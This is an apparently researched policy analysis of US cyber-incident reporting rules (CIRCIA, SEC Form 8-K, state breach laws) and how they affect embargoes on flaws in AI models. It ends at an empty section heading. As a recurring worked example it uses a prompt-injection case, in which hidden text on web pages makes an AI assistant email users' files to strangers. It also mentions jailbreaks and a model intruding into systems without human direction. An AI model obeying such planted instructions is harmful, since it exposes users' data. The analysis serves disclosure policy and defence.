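The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It will require many US organizations to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The report must contain far more technical detail than SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires, including a description of the weakness the attackers used. In return, CIRCIA protects the report more strongly than either state law does.

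The duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency published a draft, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), in April 2024. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CISA then missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and its own target of May 2026. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, for a review that can take up to 90 days, or until December 30. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still pending on November 10. CISA had apparently not published it by early December.

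The White House has not released the rule's text. In *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), the law firm Wiley finds it unclear how far CISA has changed its proposal, so companies have to prepare from the statute and the 2024 draft. Publishing the rule will not immediately start the deadlines, because the rule will set its own effective dates. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

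### Who would have to report

The statute applies to organizations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, health care, finance and information technology, and lets CISA decide which of them must report. CISA's proposal would cover any organization in these sectors that is too large to count as a small business or that meets a sector-specific criterion. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply.

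None of the criteria mentions AI. A large AI developer would probably be covered because of its size, or because it knowingly supplies software or services to the federal government. But many participants in CISA's town halls in June 2026 wanted it to drop the size criterion. If it does, a developer without federal customers might be covered only if its software meets a technical test, such as having "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources". A programming agent that runs commands on a customer's computer might meet this test, while a chatbot in a browser might not. CISA also asked for suggestions on how to treat open-source code and code repositories, according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Its decision could affect companies that host openly released models.

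### Which attacks start the deadline

An organization must report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and CISA may not set a shorter limit. The definition of a cyber incident in the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) excludes an event that "imminently, but not actually," endangers a system or its data. A researcher's private report of a flaw therefore doesn't trigger the deadline, even if an attack looks certain. An organization must report a ransom payment within 24 hours.

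The law also excludes intrusions carried out in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. This exempts hired testers, and probably researchers who follow the rules of a bug bounty.

The incident must also be substantial, which the proposal defines as causing a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, seriously affecting the safety and resilience of operations, or disrupting business. Unauthorized access through a compromised cloud provider, data host or software supplier also qualifies, and the proposal sets no minimum harm for this type of incident.

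A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot write forbidden text would not qualify as a reportable incident, because it does not endanger an information system. The hidden-text trick that makes an assistant email a user's files to a stranger could qualify. Stealing files from thousands of customers would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, though stealing one person's files probably would not. A model that broke into a company's systems without human direction could also trigger a report, because the cause of an incident does not matter. Attackers who exploit an embargoed flaw are much more likely to start this deadline than the ones in California and New York, because nobody has to be injured.

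Suppose the embargo on the hidden-text flaw begins on a Monday and a criminal starts exploiting it that Thursday. By noon on Friday, the developer has grounds to believe that many customers have lost files. Its report to CISA is due 72 hours later, at noon on Monday. Even if the finder shortens the embargo to seven days from Friday, as Project Zero and Anthropic do for flaws under attack, the report is due four days before publication.

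Companies other than the developer may also have to file. If attackers break into an AI provider and read documents that a bank keeps there, the bank may have to report the access and describe the weakness as far as it can. The bank never agreed to the embargo and may not know that it exists.

### What the report must contain

The statute requires the report to include, where applicable, "a description of the vulnerabilities exploited and the security defenses that were in place". The report must also cover the attackers' methods. CISA can decide how much detail to ask for, but it cannot drop these items without a new law.

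The CISA draft asks for the following, among other things:

- the products and versions that contained the vulnerabilities
- the controls that detected or limited the attack
- how the attackers first got in and how they extended their access
- technical details and locations of the affected systems
- indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that help others spot the same attack
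- a copy of any malicious software, if the organization has one

For the hidden-text attack, the developer would have to name the assistant and its version, explain that it obeyed instructions planted on web pages, describe the filter that failed and list the pages' addresses. The developer might be able to leave out the exact wording of the planted text, since a prompt is arguably not malicious software, but a skilled reader could probably reconstruct the attack from the rest. Of the US filings, the CIRCIA report is the most likely to contain the detail an embargo is meant to hide.

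An organization's first report has to include only the information it has. The organization must then "promptly" send substantial new information until it tells CISA that the incident is over and "fully mitigated and resolved". SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the developer decide whether to send such updates. A developer that can make an attack rarer but not impossible may find it hard to declare the incident resolved. Until it does, it could have to send CISA anything substantial that it and the finder learn about the flaw, even during the embargo.

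A developer that withholds a flaw from its report to honor an embargo may have to hand over the same technical details later, with less protection. If CISA believes that an organization has failed to report properly, it can request the missing information and, after 72 hours without an adequate answer, issue a subpoena. An answer to the request has the same protection as a report, but under the proposal an answer to the subpoena does not.

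### What the legal protections cover

The main protections are in section 681e of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. It exempts the reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state, local and tribal public-records laws, so a journalist cannot use a records request to get a copy of a CISA report from a state agency. The exemptions in California and New York are narrower and may not apply to a report held by another government.

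The exemption does not stop CISA from publishing information on its own initiative, and it does not cover other documents about the same event. For example, the confidentiality of a developer's report to Cal OES still depends on California's exemption. An organization can also designate its report as commercial, financial and proprietary information, but under the proposal it must mark the report when submitting it. Only the organization that files the report can do this, so a developer cannot do it when a customer's report describes a flaw in its system.

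Filing a report does not waive any legal privilege or trade-secret protection. A company can send CISA its lawyers' confidential analysis of an attack and still refuse to give it to someone who sues the company. But the law only preserves protections that already exist. A researcher's email describing a flaw is not normally privileged, and putting it under embargo or forwarding it to CISA does not make it privileged.

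Federal, state, local and tribal authorities may not regulate an organization, or take enforcement action against it, using information they obtained "solely" through its report to CISA. New York's attorney general, for instance, could not rely on such a report alone to sue a developer for missing the RAISE Act's deadline, but could sue if an employee, a researcher or a public filing supplied the same facts. The limit does not apply if a regulator expressly lets organizations meet its own reporting duty by filing with CISA. Information from reports may also inform new cybersecurity rules. If CISA obtains the facts by subpoena, it may pass them to the Justice Department or a regulator for enforcement.

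Prosecutors may also use a report to pursue crimes arising from the incident. This could affect a researcher whose testing went too far, because the organization must identify anyone it reasonably believes is responsible. The risk is small for ordinary research, which rarely causes a substantial incident.

Nobody may sue over the submission of a required report that complies with the law and CISA's rule. If a finder had signed a nondisclosure agreement with a developer and sued only because the developer described the flaw in its report to CISA, the court would have to dismiss the case. The finder could still sue if the developer also told a journalist.

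No one can obtain the report in a lawsuit or use it as evidence. This protection also covers drafts and other material that the organization created only to prepare the report. It does not cover the incident itself or records made for other purposes, such as server logs, the finder's original email or an engineer's account of the flaw. The proposal would require organizations to keep logs and forensic reports for at least two years. A customer who sued over stolen files could seek these records and learn how the flaw worked, although a judge might limit who could see them.

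### How CISA must share what it learns

Much of CIRCIA's purpose is to warn others, which conflicts with an embargo. CISA must immediately review each report to see whether it involves a continuing threat or vulnerability. If it does, CISA must quickly send "actionable, anonymized" warning signs and defensive measures to those who need them, who may include infrastructure operators, technology providers, state governments and security researchers. CISA must also publish quarterly summaries of what it has learned from the reports.

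Within 24 hours, CISA must share the information in each report with the federal agencies that oversee the affected sectors, and with any others that the president or a delegate selects. Several agencies could therefore know about an embargoed flaw four days after the developer first believed an incident had occurred. They may use the report only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, identifying threats and vulnerabilities, preventing serious harm and prosecuting crimes, but not for offensive hacking, which isn't listed. A federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must also send it to CISA within 24 hours, and CISA must follow any stricter confidentiality rules that bind that agency.

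When CISA warns infrastructure operators or the public, it must conceal the victim's identity, but not the product or the flaw. If a bank reports that it was attacked through an AI assistant, CISA could name the assistant without identifying the bank. If the assistant's developer was the victim, naming the product might reveal who filed the report, so CISA might have to describe the attack in more general terms.

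The warnings could also reach other developers whose systems have the same flaw. The state laws do not specifically assign anyone to warn them. A private warning that hidden text is hijacking assistants, with advice on filtering it, would help competitors protect their users without having to include a working attack.

### Whether the sharing principles could protect an embargo

The same section of the U.S. Code offers a possible compromise by requiring CISA's director to develop principles on "the timing and manner" of sharing vulnerability information from the reports. These principles must be consistent with common industry practice and with US and international standards. Since coordinated disclosure is common practice, the principles could have officials contact the developer first, share only defensive advice while a fix is under way, and restrict the full description to a few people.

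They would probably not justify a long embargo, because attackers have already exploited any vulnerability described in a required report, and industry practice allows much less time in such cases. Principles that followed the seven-day windows of Project Zero and Anthropic would give a developer a week to prepare a fix or a temporary defense. That is unlikely to be enough for a flaw that requires retraining a model.

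The principles also could not easily override the 24-hour deadline for sharing with other agencies. They could arguably limit how much technical detail CISA shares and how recipients handle it, because the statute requires CISA to share "in accordance with" section 681e, which includes the principles. The law does not require CISA to consult the finder or the developer, and it gives neither an explicit way to enforce the principles.

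It is unclear whether CISA has published any principles, and the statute sets no deadline for them. CISA left the law's information-sharing duties out of its 2024 proposal because Congress had imposed them on federal agencies rather than companies. The proposal's overview of those duties does not mention the principles. The final rule could therefore take effect without including guidance for companies on how CISA will treat an unfixed flaw.

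### Objections to collecting technical details

In 2022, before writing its proposal, CISA asked for views on several parts of the future rule, including the requirement to describe exploited vulnerabilities. Google Cloud and the security company Tenable were among those that raised concerns about how the agency would keep the information confidential. Wiley reports that after the proposal appeared, commenters objected that its "expansive" requirements would gather sensitive information from victims.

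Some participants raised the objection again at the June 2026 town halls. The lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) report in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that these participants warned it would be dangerous to collect details of many organizations' systems, defenses and unmitigated vulnerabilities in one place. An intruder could learn which vulnerabilities could still be exploited and at which organizations. The statute requires CISA to protect the reports at least to the federal government's "moderate" security standard, the middle of three levels, but intruders have breached CISA's systems before.

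CISA acknowledged the concern, invited suggestions for narrowing the contents of reports, and noted that organizations could file a brief report first and add information later. Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that the agency may accept less detail in exchange for speed. A brief first report would help during the first days of an embargo, but the organization would still have to send the details once it had them. CISA could reduce the danger further by initially asking for only the type of flaw and the affected product, and requesting the full description only if needed to warn others.

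### Voluntary reports in the meantime

Until the rule takes effect, private companies can report incidents to CISA voluntarily. On November 9, 2026, the agency introduced a more detailed form for these reports, which asks about attackers' behavior using the categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking methods. Mascellino notes that CISA did not say whether it would use the form under CIRCIA.

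Companies can seek protection under an older program for critical infrastructure information. The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* exempts such information from the Freedom of Information Act if the sender includes an express statement claiming protection. The program covers only information related to the security of critical infrastructure, so a flaw in a consumer chatbot might not qualify.

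CIRCIA extends its protections to voluntary reports of cyber incidents. The U.S. Code delays the mandatory duties until the dates in the final rule but does not explicitly delay the protections, so the public-records exemption arguably applies already. The ban on lawsuits is less certain to apply yet, because it depends on compliance with a rule that CISA has not issued. A report of a flaw that nobody has exploited gets neither protection, since it does not describe a cyber incident.

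A third law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, comes closer to covering unexploited flaws. It bars lawsuits against private parties for properly sharing "cyber threat indicators", which include vulnerabilities. But it leaves private contracts in force, so it would probably not excuse a developer or finder who broke a signed embargo by telling CISA. As of early November 2026, a temporary extension kept the law's liability protections in place until December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend them through 2035.

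## The SEC's Form 8-K rule and the delay granted to F5 in 2025

Reports to CISA stay largely out of public view. A listed US company must also disclose material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those important to investors, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The company must file the form within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and anyone can read it as soon as the company files it.

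By early December 2026, the SEC had apparently not proposed to narrow or repeal Item 1.05, so the version it adopted in 2023 still applies. Five banking associations asked for repeal in May 2025, in a request posted on the SEC's *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* page. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) lists a plan to "rationalize disclosure practices", with a proposal due in October 2026, which is broad enough to include Item 1.05. But the three drafts that the SEC sent to the White House in August covered executive pay, proxy solicitation and shareholder proposals, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026). The SEC's November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), also concerns pay. Repeal is still possible, since the SEC proposed in May 2026 to rescind its climate disclosure rules entirely, according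 to GableGotwals' *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (2026).

### From discovery to public filing

The SEC (2023) requires a company to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. The four business days run from that decision, not from the discovery. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, a test the Supreme Court set out in 1976. The rule has no dollar threshold, and companies must consider damage to their reputation and customer relationships as well as direct costs.

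The same attack can therefore be material for a small company and immaterial for Microsoft. The materiality test also covers events that the state AI laws do not, such as a theft of model weights that injures nobody. Investors would almost certainly want to know about such a theft if the developer's shares are listed and the model is its main asset.

A private report of a flaw does not start the deadline. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that "jeopardizes" those systems or the information in them, and a weakness that nobody has used is not an occurrence. The SEC's threshold is still lower than CIRCIA's, which excludes events that endanger a system without harming it. The SEC also counts accidents, so if a flaw in a chatbot leaves customers' conversations open to strangers, the company has to assess whether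 the exposure is material, even if it cannot tell whether anyone read the conversations.

In the earlier example of the hidden-text attack, the developer realizes on a Friday that many customers have lost files, and the finder shortens the embargo so that it ends the following Friday. If the developer decides on Monday that the attack is material, its Form 8-K is due that Friday, when the embargo ends. If it decides on Wednesday, the form is due the next Tuesday, four days after the finder has published. A longer embargo would still be in effect on either due date.

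A developer cannot freely postpone deciding whether an incident is material to suit an embargo. The SEC considers it unreasonable delay if, for example, a board committee puts off its meeting beyond the time it would normally need. It is arguable whether New York's RAISE Act allows the same tactic. A company that follows its usual procedures has more time, because the SEC accepts that it may need to gather facts first.

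The definition also covers systems that a company uses but does not own. A listed bank that loses important files through a developer's AI assistant may have to make its own public filing, even if the developer is privately held.

### What the filing can leave out

The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material effects on the business. Under an instruction to Item 1.05, it does not have to give technical information about its planned response, systems or potential vulnerabilities "in such detail as would impede" its response or remediation. The SEC also dropped a plan to make companies state whether they had fixed the problem, so they do not have to disclose that a flaw is still unfixed.

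The developer could describe the hidden-text attack by writing that an unauthorized party had used its assistant to obtain files belonging to about 40,000 customers, that the developer had restricted the feature, and that it expected to lose some contracts. Investors could judge from this how serious the attack was. Attackers would learn which product to examine, but not that web pages could carry instructions to the assistant. The report to CISA would have to explain how the attack worked.

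The instruction protects only the filing company's response. Suppose a jailbreak works on five developers' models, and one developer has already fixed its own. Describing the jailbreak would no longer impede that company's remediation, but it would endanger users of the other four models. In practice, the company could still leave out the jailbreak prompt, because investors rarely need it to judge the damage.

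If the company does not yet know the effects of an incident, it must say so and amend the form within four business days of learning them. The amendment need only cover the effects on the business, so the company does not have to publish more about the flaw as the investigation proceeds.

Long silences also create a risk of insider trading. In guidance from 2018, the SEC advised companies to consider restricting share trading by insiders between an incident and its disclosure. Under an embargo, finders, coordinators and other vendors may also know about the undisclosed flaw. Anyone who receives such information in confidence and trades on it may be breaking insider-trading law.

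### How the Attorney General can delay a filing

A company can withhold the existence of a material incident only if the US Attorney General determines in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days from the date the form was due, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify another 60. The delays can total 60 days for public safety and 120 for national security, according to ABA Banking Journal. After that, only the SEC can extend the delay, through what the National Law Review calls an "exemptive order".

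A company applies for a delay through the FBI, which passes suitable requests to the Justice Department. It must apply as soon as it decides that the incident is material. The Record reports that the FBI will deny any later request, though it encourages companies to make contact before they decide. According to Paul Hastings, the request must describe the known or suspected vulnerabilities that the intruder used and the company's progress in fixing them. A company seeking a delay must therefore reveal the embargoed flaw to federal investigators.

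A company that requests a delay must still file by the due date unless the Attorney General has agreed to the delay by then. If the Attorney General withdraws a delay early, the company has four business days from the notice to file, as Mondaq's *Corp Fin Issues New CDIs on Delaying Form 8-Ks* explains. A developer that planned to publish a flaw alongside its fix in three weeks could therefore have to file within days.

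In December 2023, the Department of Justice (2023) published guidelines on when it would approve a delay. They describe four situations:

- The attackers probably used a technique that has no well-known mitigation.
- The incident affects systems holding sensitive government information, and disclosure would expose them to further attack.
- The company is repairing critical infrastructure or a critical system, and revealing that it knows of the attack would undermine the work.
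- A government agency believes that disclosure would cause harm, for instance by exposing a source or spoiling an operation against the attackers.

The first comes closest to a coordinated-disclosure embargo. Mondaq's *DOJ Issues New Guidelines on National Security Exception* explains that disclosure "could draw attention to an ongoing vulnerability" and lead to further incidents. A zero-day, a flaw with no fix available, is the obvious example. The company must still show a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and a promise to a researcher is not a ground for delay.

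### F5's 67 days of silence

F5, a Seattle company, makes BIG-IP, a line of products that direct and protect network traffic for large organizations. F5 disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2025), filed on October 15, that it had learned on August 9 of an intrusion by a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor". The intruder had kept long-term access to the systems where F5 developed BIG-IP and stored engineering knowledge. It stole parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed vulnerabilities that F5 was still working on.

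The intruder had therefore taken some of the secrets that an embargo is meant to protect. On September 12, the Justice Department determined that a delay was warranted. F5 filed the form and released fixes on October 15. WASOC's *F5 Security Incident And Critical Updates* (2025), an advisory from a Western Australian government security team, describes a coordinated release of patches for multiple vulnerabilities across F5's products.

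The filing does not give the date on which F5 decided that the intrusion was material, but the rules narrow the range. F5 had four business days after that decision to file the form, and the Attorney General had to act before the form was due. If F5 followed the rules, it decided no earlier than September 8 and presumably no later than September 12, because the FBI accepts delay requests only at the time of the decision. The form would then have been due between September 12 and 18, and a single 30-day delay would account for the October date.

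About half of the 67 days passed before F5 had any permission to stay silent. F5 got roughly as much time from the flexible standard for deciding materiality as from the Attorney General's delay. It did not explain why the materiality decision took a month. Investigators may have needed that long to find out what the intruder had copied, but a company with an awkward embargo would also have a reason to investigate slowly.

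An F5 spokesperson would not say why the department had approved the delay, according to *Cyber giant F5 Networks says government hackers had ‘long-term’ access*. The likely reason is that F5 had no patches ready for its customers. Other attackers would have learned from a September announcement, even one without technical details, that BIG-IP had unfixed flaws worth looking for. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that US and British agencies issued alerts after the disclosure, and that a senior US official warned of potentially catastrophic compromises.

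The delay, though, kept customers from learning that they were at risk, so they could not isolate their devices or search for signs of intrusion. An embargo normally keeps a flaw from attackers, but here a capable attacker already had the information. F5 reported that it knew of no exploitation of the undisclosed flaws and no undisclosed critical ones, which makes the delay look reasonable in hindsight. If the intruder had stolen a working method for taking over the devices, an early warning might have helped customers more than an orderly release.

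In its filing, F5 named BIG-IP, the systems involved and the kinds of files taken, and disclosed that some files contained configuration details for a small percentage of customers. It did not describe any vulnerability. The technical-detail instruction would have allowed F5 to omit the same information in September, so the Justice Department's delay served to keep the theft itself secret.

Investors have since sued F5. Glancy Law's *F5, Inc* page describes a class action on behalf of people who bought F5 shares between October 28, 2024 and October 27, 2025, a period that includes the whole delay. The Attorney General's approval postpones the form but does not determine whether a company's other statements to investors during the delay were misleading.

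### Why an AI developer would rarely get the same delay

A listed AI developer could face a similar theft. Its records would include bug-bounty reports, internal test results and perhaps collections of prompts that defeat its safety training. An intruder who copied these files would have a list of ways to misuse the model, many of them still under embargo. F5's case gives the developer a precedent for asking to delay disclosing the theft while it works on the flaws.

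F5's patches could fix the problem for customers who installed them. An AI developer may have no equivalent fix for a jailbreak, so the flaw might still be partly open after the maximum delay of 120 days. The developer would do better to ask for time to complete a particular defense, such as a new filter, than for a delay until it has solved the problem.

Most attacks on AI models are weak candidates for the category covering techniques with no well-known mitigation, because the general techniques are already public. Attackers know that hidden text can hijack an assistant, so they learn little when a company announces another such attack. A new method that worked on every major model would be a better candidate, particularly if hospitals or power companies relied on those models.

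The Justice Department decides whether to allow a delay based on the danger posed by the disclosure rather than by the incident. Item 1.05 lets a company announce an incident without describing the flaw. Such a general announcement seldom endangers anyone, and the department expects companies to write one where they can. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Department of Justice Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determination Guidelines* concludes that delays will not be available for most incidents. The short time allowed for applying rules out more companies. AT&T obtained two successive delays before F5 did, in May and June 2024, and disclosed that July that intruders had copied records of its customers' calls and texts.

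### The penalties for saying too little

A company that describes an incident vaguely to avoid revealing a flaw risks misleading its investors. On October 22, 2024, the SEC announced penalties against four technology companies over how they had described intrusions connected with SolarWinds, a software maker whose updates hackers had used to reach its customers.

| Company | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
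|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions and the theft of gigabytes of data. |
| Avaya | $1 million | It reported access to a limited number of emails, although it knew that the intruder had also reached at least 145 shared files. |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It knew of the intrusion but described cyber risks in generic terms. |
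| Mimecast | $990,000 | It did not disclose what kind of code the intruder took or how many encrypted credentials it accessed. |

The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Their statements predated Item 1.05, so the cases relied on older rules against misleading investors, which would remain in force if Item 1.05 were repealed.

None of the four companies had to publish an unfixed flaw. Unisys could have corrected its risk warning with one sentence acknowledging that the intrusions had occurred. Similarly, an AI developer that knows criminals are using a jailbreak can withhold the prompt, but it should not describe the bypassing of its safeguards as something that only "could" happen.

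The case against Mimecast is harder to reconcile with an embargo, because the SEC wanted more detail about the stolen material. Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the penalties and warned that companies afraid of being second-guessed might fill their Item 1.05 filings with immaterial detail. A developer with the same fear might describe the weakness more fully than the rule requires.

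The SEC's enforcement has since eased. According to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update* (2026), the agency dropped its lawsuit against SolarWinds in November 2025. Shareholders can still sue, and the SEC could resume bringing such cases under later leadership.

### The case for repealing Item 1.05

SIFMA, a securities-industry association, and four banking groups argue for repealing the Form 8-K rule in *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K*, a letter they sent to the SEC in April 2026. Financial companies already face at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements for cyber incidents. The groups argue that a public filing within four business days alerts attackers while the company and agencies such as CISA are still trying to contain the damage. They also say that disclosing an ongoing incident helps other attackers exploit an "unresolved vulnerability".

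They also report that criminals use the rule to extort victims, threatening to report them to the SEC unless they pay. In November 2023, before companies had to comply with Item 1.05, a ransomware gang filed an SEC complaint against MeridianLink, a lending-software company it had attacked. A company that files early also commits itself publicly while the facts are still changing, so it may face shareholder lawsuits, and its insurer may use the filing to deny a claim.

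The groups find the Attorney General delay provision too narrow and too complex. Most state breach laws let the police ask for a postponement on wider grounds. When the SEC adopted the rule, Peirce (2023) also criticized its "overly narrow law enforcement exception" and its general disregard for other disclosure laws.

The groups would rather use Item 8.01, an optional part of Form 8-K with no deadline. They count about 50 cyber-related filings under Item 8.01 since May 2024, while filings under the mandatory Item 1.05 fell by more than half in 2025. They take this as evidence that Item 1.05 is unnecessary. A simpler explanation is that companies were following a senior SEC official, who told them in May 2024 to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents and report others elsewhere.

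The reply on behalf of investors is that optional disclosure was uneven. Before the rule, SEC staff found that companies that reported material incidents mostly did so in their annual reports, in varying detail. US law imposes no general duty to announce bad news at once, so without Item 1.05 a company could wait months. People who bought its shares in the meantime would pay a price that did not reflect the attack, and confidential reports to CISA or warnings to technical staff would not help them.

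The groups' argument about attackers is weaker for embargoes than they suggest. Item 1.05 does not require companies to describe the flaw, and the letter's evidence is extortion threats, not cases in which a filing revealed how an attack worked. The letter's stronger argument is that even an announcement without details can attract attackers to a product with no fix, as might have happened to F5. A somewhat wider power to delay would address that problem while keeping the duty to disclose.

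*Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) notes that the banking groups were also asking Congress to keep a law on confidential threat-sharing. Both requests favor secrecy, since the groups want to tell the government about attacks early and the public later. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that Uyeda suggested a more modest reform, streamlining Item 106, the separate rule on how companies describe their cybersecurity in annual reports. That change would leave the four-day deadline in place.

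### What a prospectus must say about a known flaw

Item 1.05 already applies to Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which develop AI models and have listed shares. Foreign companies that list in the United States, such as Alibaba, generally use Form 6-K, which is based on what they disclose abroad and has no four-day limit. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. A company in its position becomes subject to Form 8-K requirements once its registration statement, which contains the prospectus, takes effect.

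Until then, the company's main duty is to describe in its prospectus the material risks of investing in it, and to add any other material information needed to keep its statements from misleading readers. No rule requires it to list known flaws. Most embargoed flaws are too minor to be material, but one might be if it could make the company withdraw its main product, lose a large government contract or abandon a feature on which its growth forecasts depend.

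This duty can cover a flaw that nobody has exploited, which no other US rule discussed so far clearly does. For example, in March 2018 Google discovered a bug in its social network Google+ that had exposed users' private profile data to outside apps for about three years. Google fixed the bug, found no evidence of misuse and did not disclose it. Alphabet's next two quarterly reports stated that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue a claim that these reports were misleading, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle. A prospectus that presents a known problem as a mere possibility invites the same claim.

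The standard for a prospectus is stricter in that, under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can generally recover losses from the company for a material misstatement or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. An honest belief that an embargo required silence would therefore be no defense.

A developer can usually satisfy the duty without breaking an embargo. It could disclose that researchers have found ways to make its agents ignore instructions, that it has not fully fixed some of them, and that customers might restrict their use of the product as a result. It would not have to name the researchers or describe the method. Strict bug-bounty terms don't prevent this either, because they usually bind the finder more than the company.

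A developer can also control the timing of a share sale more easily than that of a Form 8-K. If it cannot describe a material flaw accurately without endangering users, it can postpone the sale until it has a defense in place.

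## State breach laws: personal data exposed through ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot

All 50 states require a company to notify people when certain personal data about them leaks, and most also require it to notify a state official. These duties apply whether or not the company is publicly traded and however much the leak costs it, so an AI developer may have to notify its users of a leak too small to report to investors on Form 8-K.

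The applicable law generally depends on where the affected people live, so one leak from a popular chatbot can start dozens of deadlines. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, counts 20 jurisdictions that set a deadline in days, from 30 to 60. The other 31 use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay".

### What starts a breach deadline

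Breach laws protect only a short list of data. California's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a breach as the "unauthorized acquisition" of computerized data that compromises the personal information a business maintains. Personal information means a name combined with a sensitive item, such as a Social Security number, a driver's license number, medical information, or a card number with any code needed to use it. An email address with its password also counts, but a name with only a phone number or home address does not.

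New York's list is similar, but its law also covers access alone. Under the New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025), signs that someone viewed the data can be enough to establish a breach. A stranger who reads a customer's medical file on screen without copying it has caused a breach in New York, but arguably not in California.

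A private report of a flaw does not start either deadline if nobody has obtained the data. Once somebody has, one person's record is enough, which is a lower threshold than in the laws on AI incidents and critical infrastructure. If a criminal uses the hidden-text trick to take a single tax return containing a name and a Social Security number, the theft is probably too small to report to CISA, but it is a breach in both states.

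People type almost anything into AI assistants, which makes the states' lists of personal data harder to apply. A leaked conversation may contain a diagnosis, a password or a relative's bank details. A developer that exposes 10,000 conversations may have to search them all for listed data and identify the people it concerns, some of whom may never have used the product.

### Deadlines in California, New York and Massachusetts

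Massachusetts is a useful contrast because it sets no number of days and treats descriptions of the attack very differently.

| | California | New York | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Unauthorized acquisition of listed data | Unauthorized access to listed data, or acquisition of it | Unauthorized acquisition or use of listed data |
| Time to notify residents | 30 days from discovery or notification | 30 days from discovery | "as soon as practicable and without unreasonable delay" |
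| Grounds for delay | Criminal investigation; determining the scope and restoring the system | Criminal investigation | Criminal investigation |
| State officials who receive notice | Attorney general, if more than 500 residents receive notices | Attorney general, Department of State and state police | Attorney general and consumer affairs office |
| Cause of the breach in residents' notices | General description, if possible | Not required | Forbidden |
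| Public access | Attorney general posts sample notices | Records request | State posts sample notices; records request for the fuller version |

Since January 1, 2026, California has required breach notices within 30 days of discovery. Before that, the state's 2002 breach law, the first in the country, required notice only "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement* (2025). Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that only about 10% of California notices from 2020 to 2025 would have met the new limit. It seems to have counted from the date of the breach rather than its discovery, so the figure probably overstates how late companies were.

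A company has 15 days after notifying residents to send California's attorney general a sample of the notice, so the attorney general may not learn of a breach until day 45, long after Cal OES would have received a report of a critical safety incident. In New York, a company must notify state officials even if the breach affects only one resident. It must also notify the state's Department of Financial Services, but only if that department already regulates it under its cybersecurity rules.

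### Who can read the notices

The statute prevents officials from withholding a sample notice as a police investigative record, and the California Attorney General publishes the samples in a searchable list. The list shows each organization's name, the date of the breach and the date it reported. For example, Indico Data Solutions, which sells AI software for processing documents, appears with a breach on May 5, 2026, and a report on August 27. The entry does not show whether a flaw in an AI product was involved. An attacker would learn little from the list, but might learn somewhat more from the notice itself.

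New York seems to be less open. *In New York, breach reports are up 40%* (2016) criticized the state for no longer making its breach reports conveniently available online. In a reply in MuckRock's *Breach reports (Department of State)*, New York's Department of State directs people who want the notices to the attorney general's portal. Nationally, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts 36 jurisdictions that require notice to a state agency and 21 that publish breach data on searchable portals.

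The Massachusetts Legislature's *Duty to report known security breach or unauthorized use of personal information* bars a company from describing the nature of the breach in its notice to residents, but requires that description in its notice to officials. This gives an embargo only limited protection, because the state must post the residents' notice within one business day of receiving it and explain how to file a public-records request for the officials' version. Other exemptions might let the state remove parts of that version before releasing it.

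The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 768* (2023) requires a company to give the attorney general a "detailed description" of any breach involving at least 250 residents within 30 days of determining that it occurred. The attorney general publishes a list of these reports but must leave out information that "may compromise a data system's security", a description that fits an unfixed AI flaw well. California's breach law has no equivalent, so a company there has to leave details of the flaw out of its notice if it wants to keep them secret.

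### Whether an unfixed flaw can postpone notice

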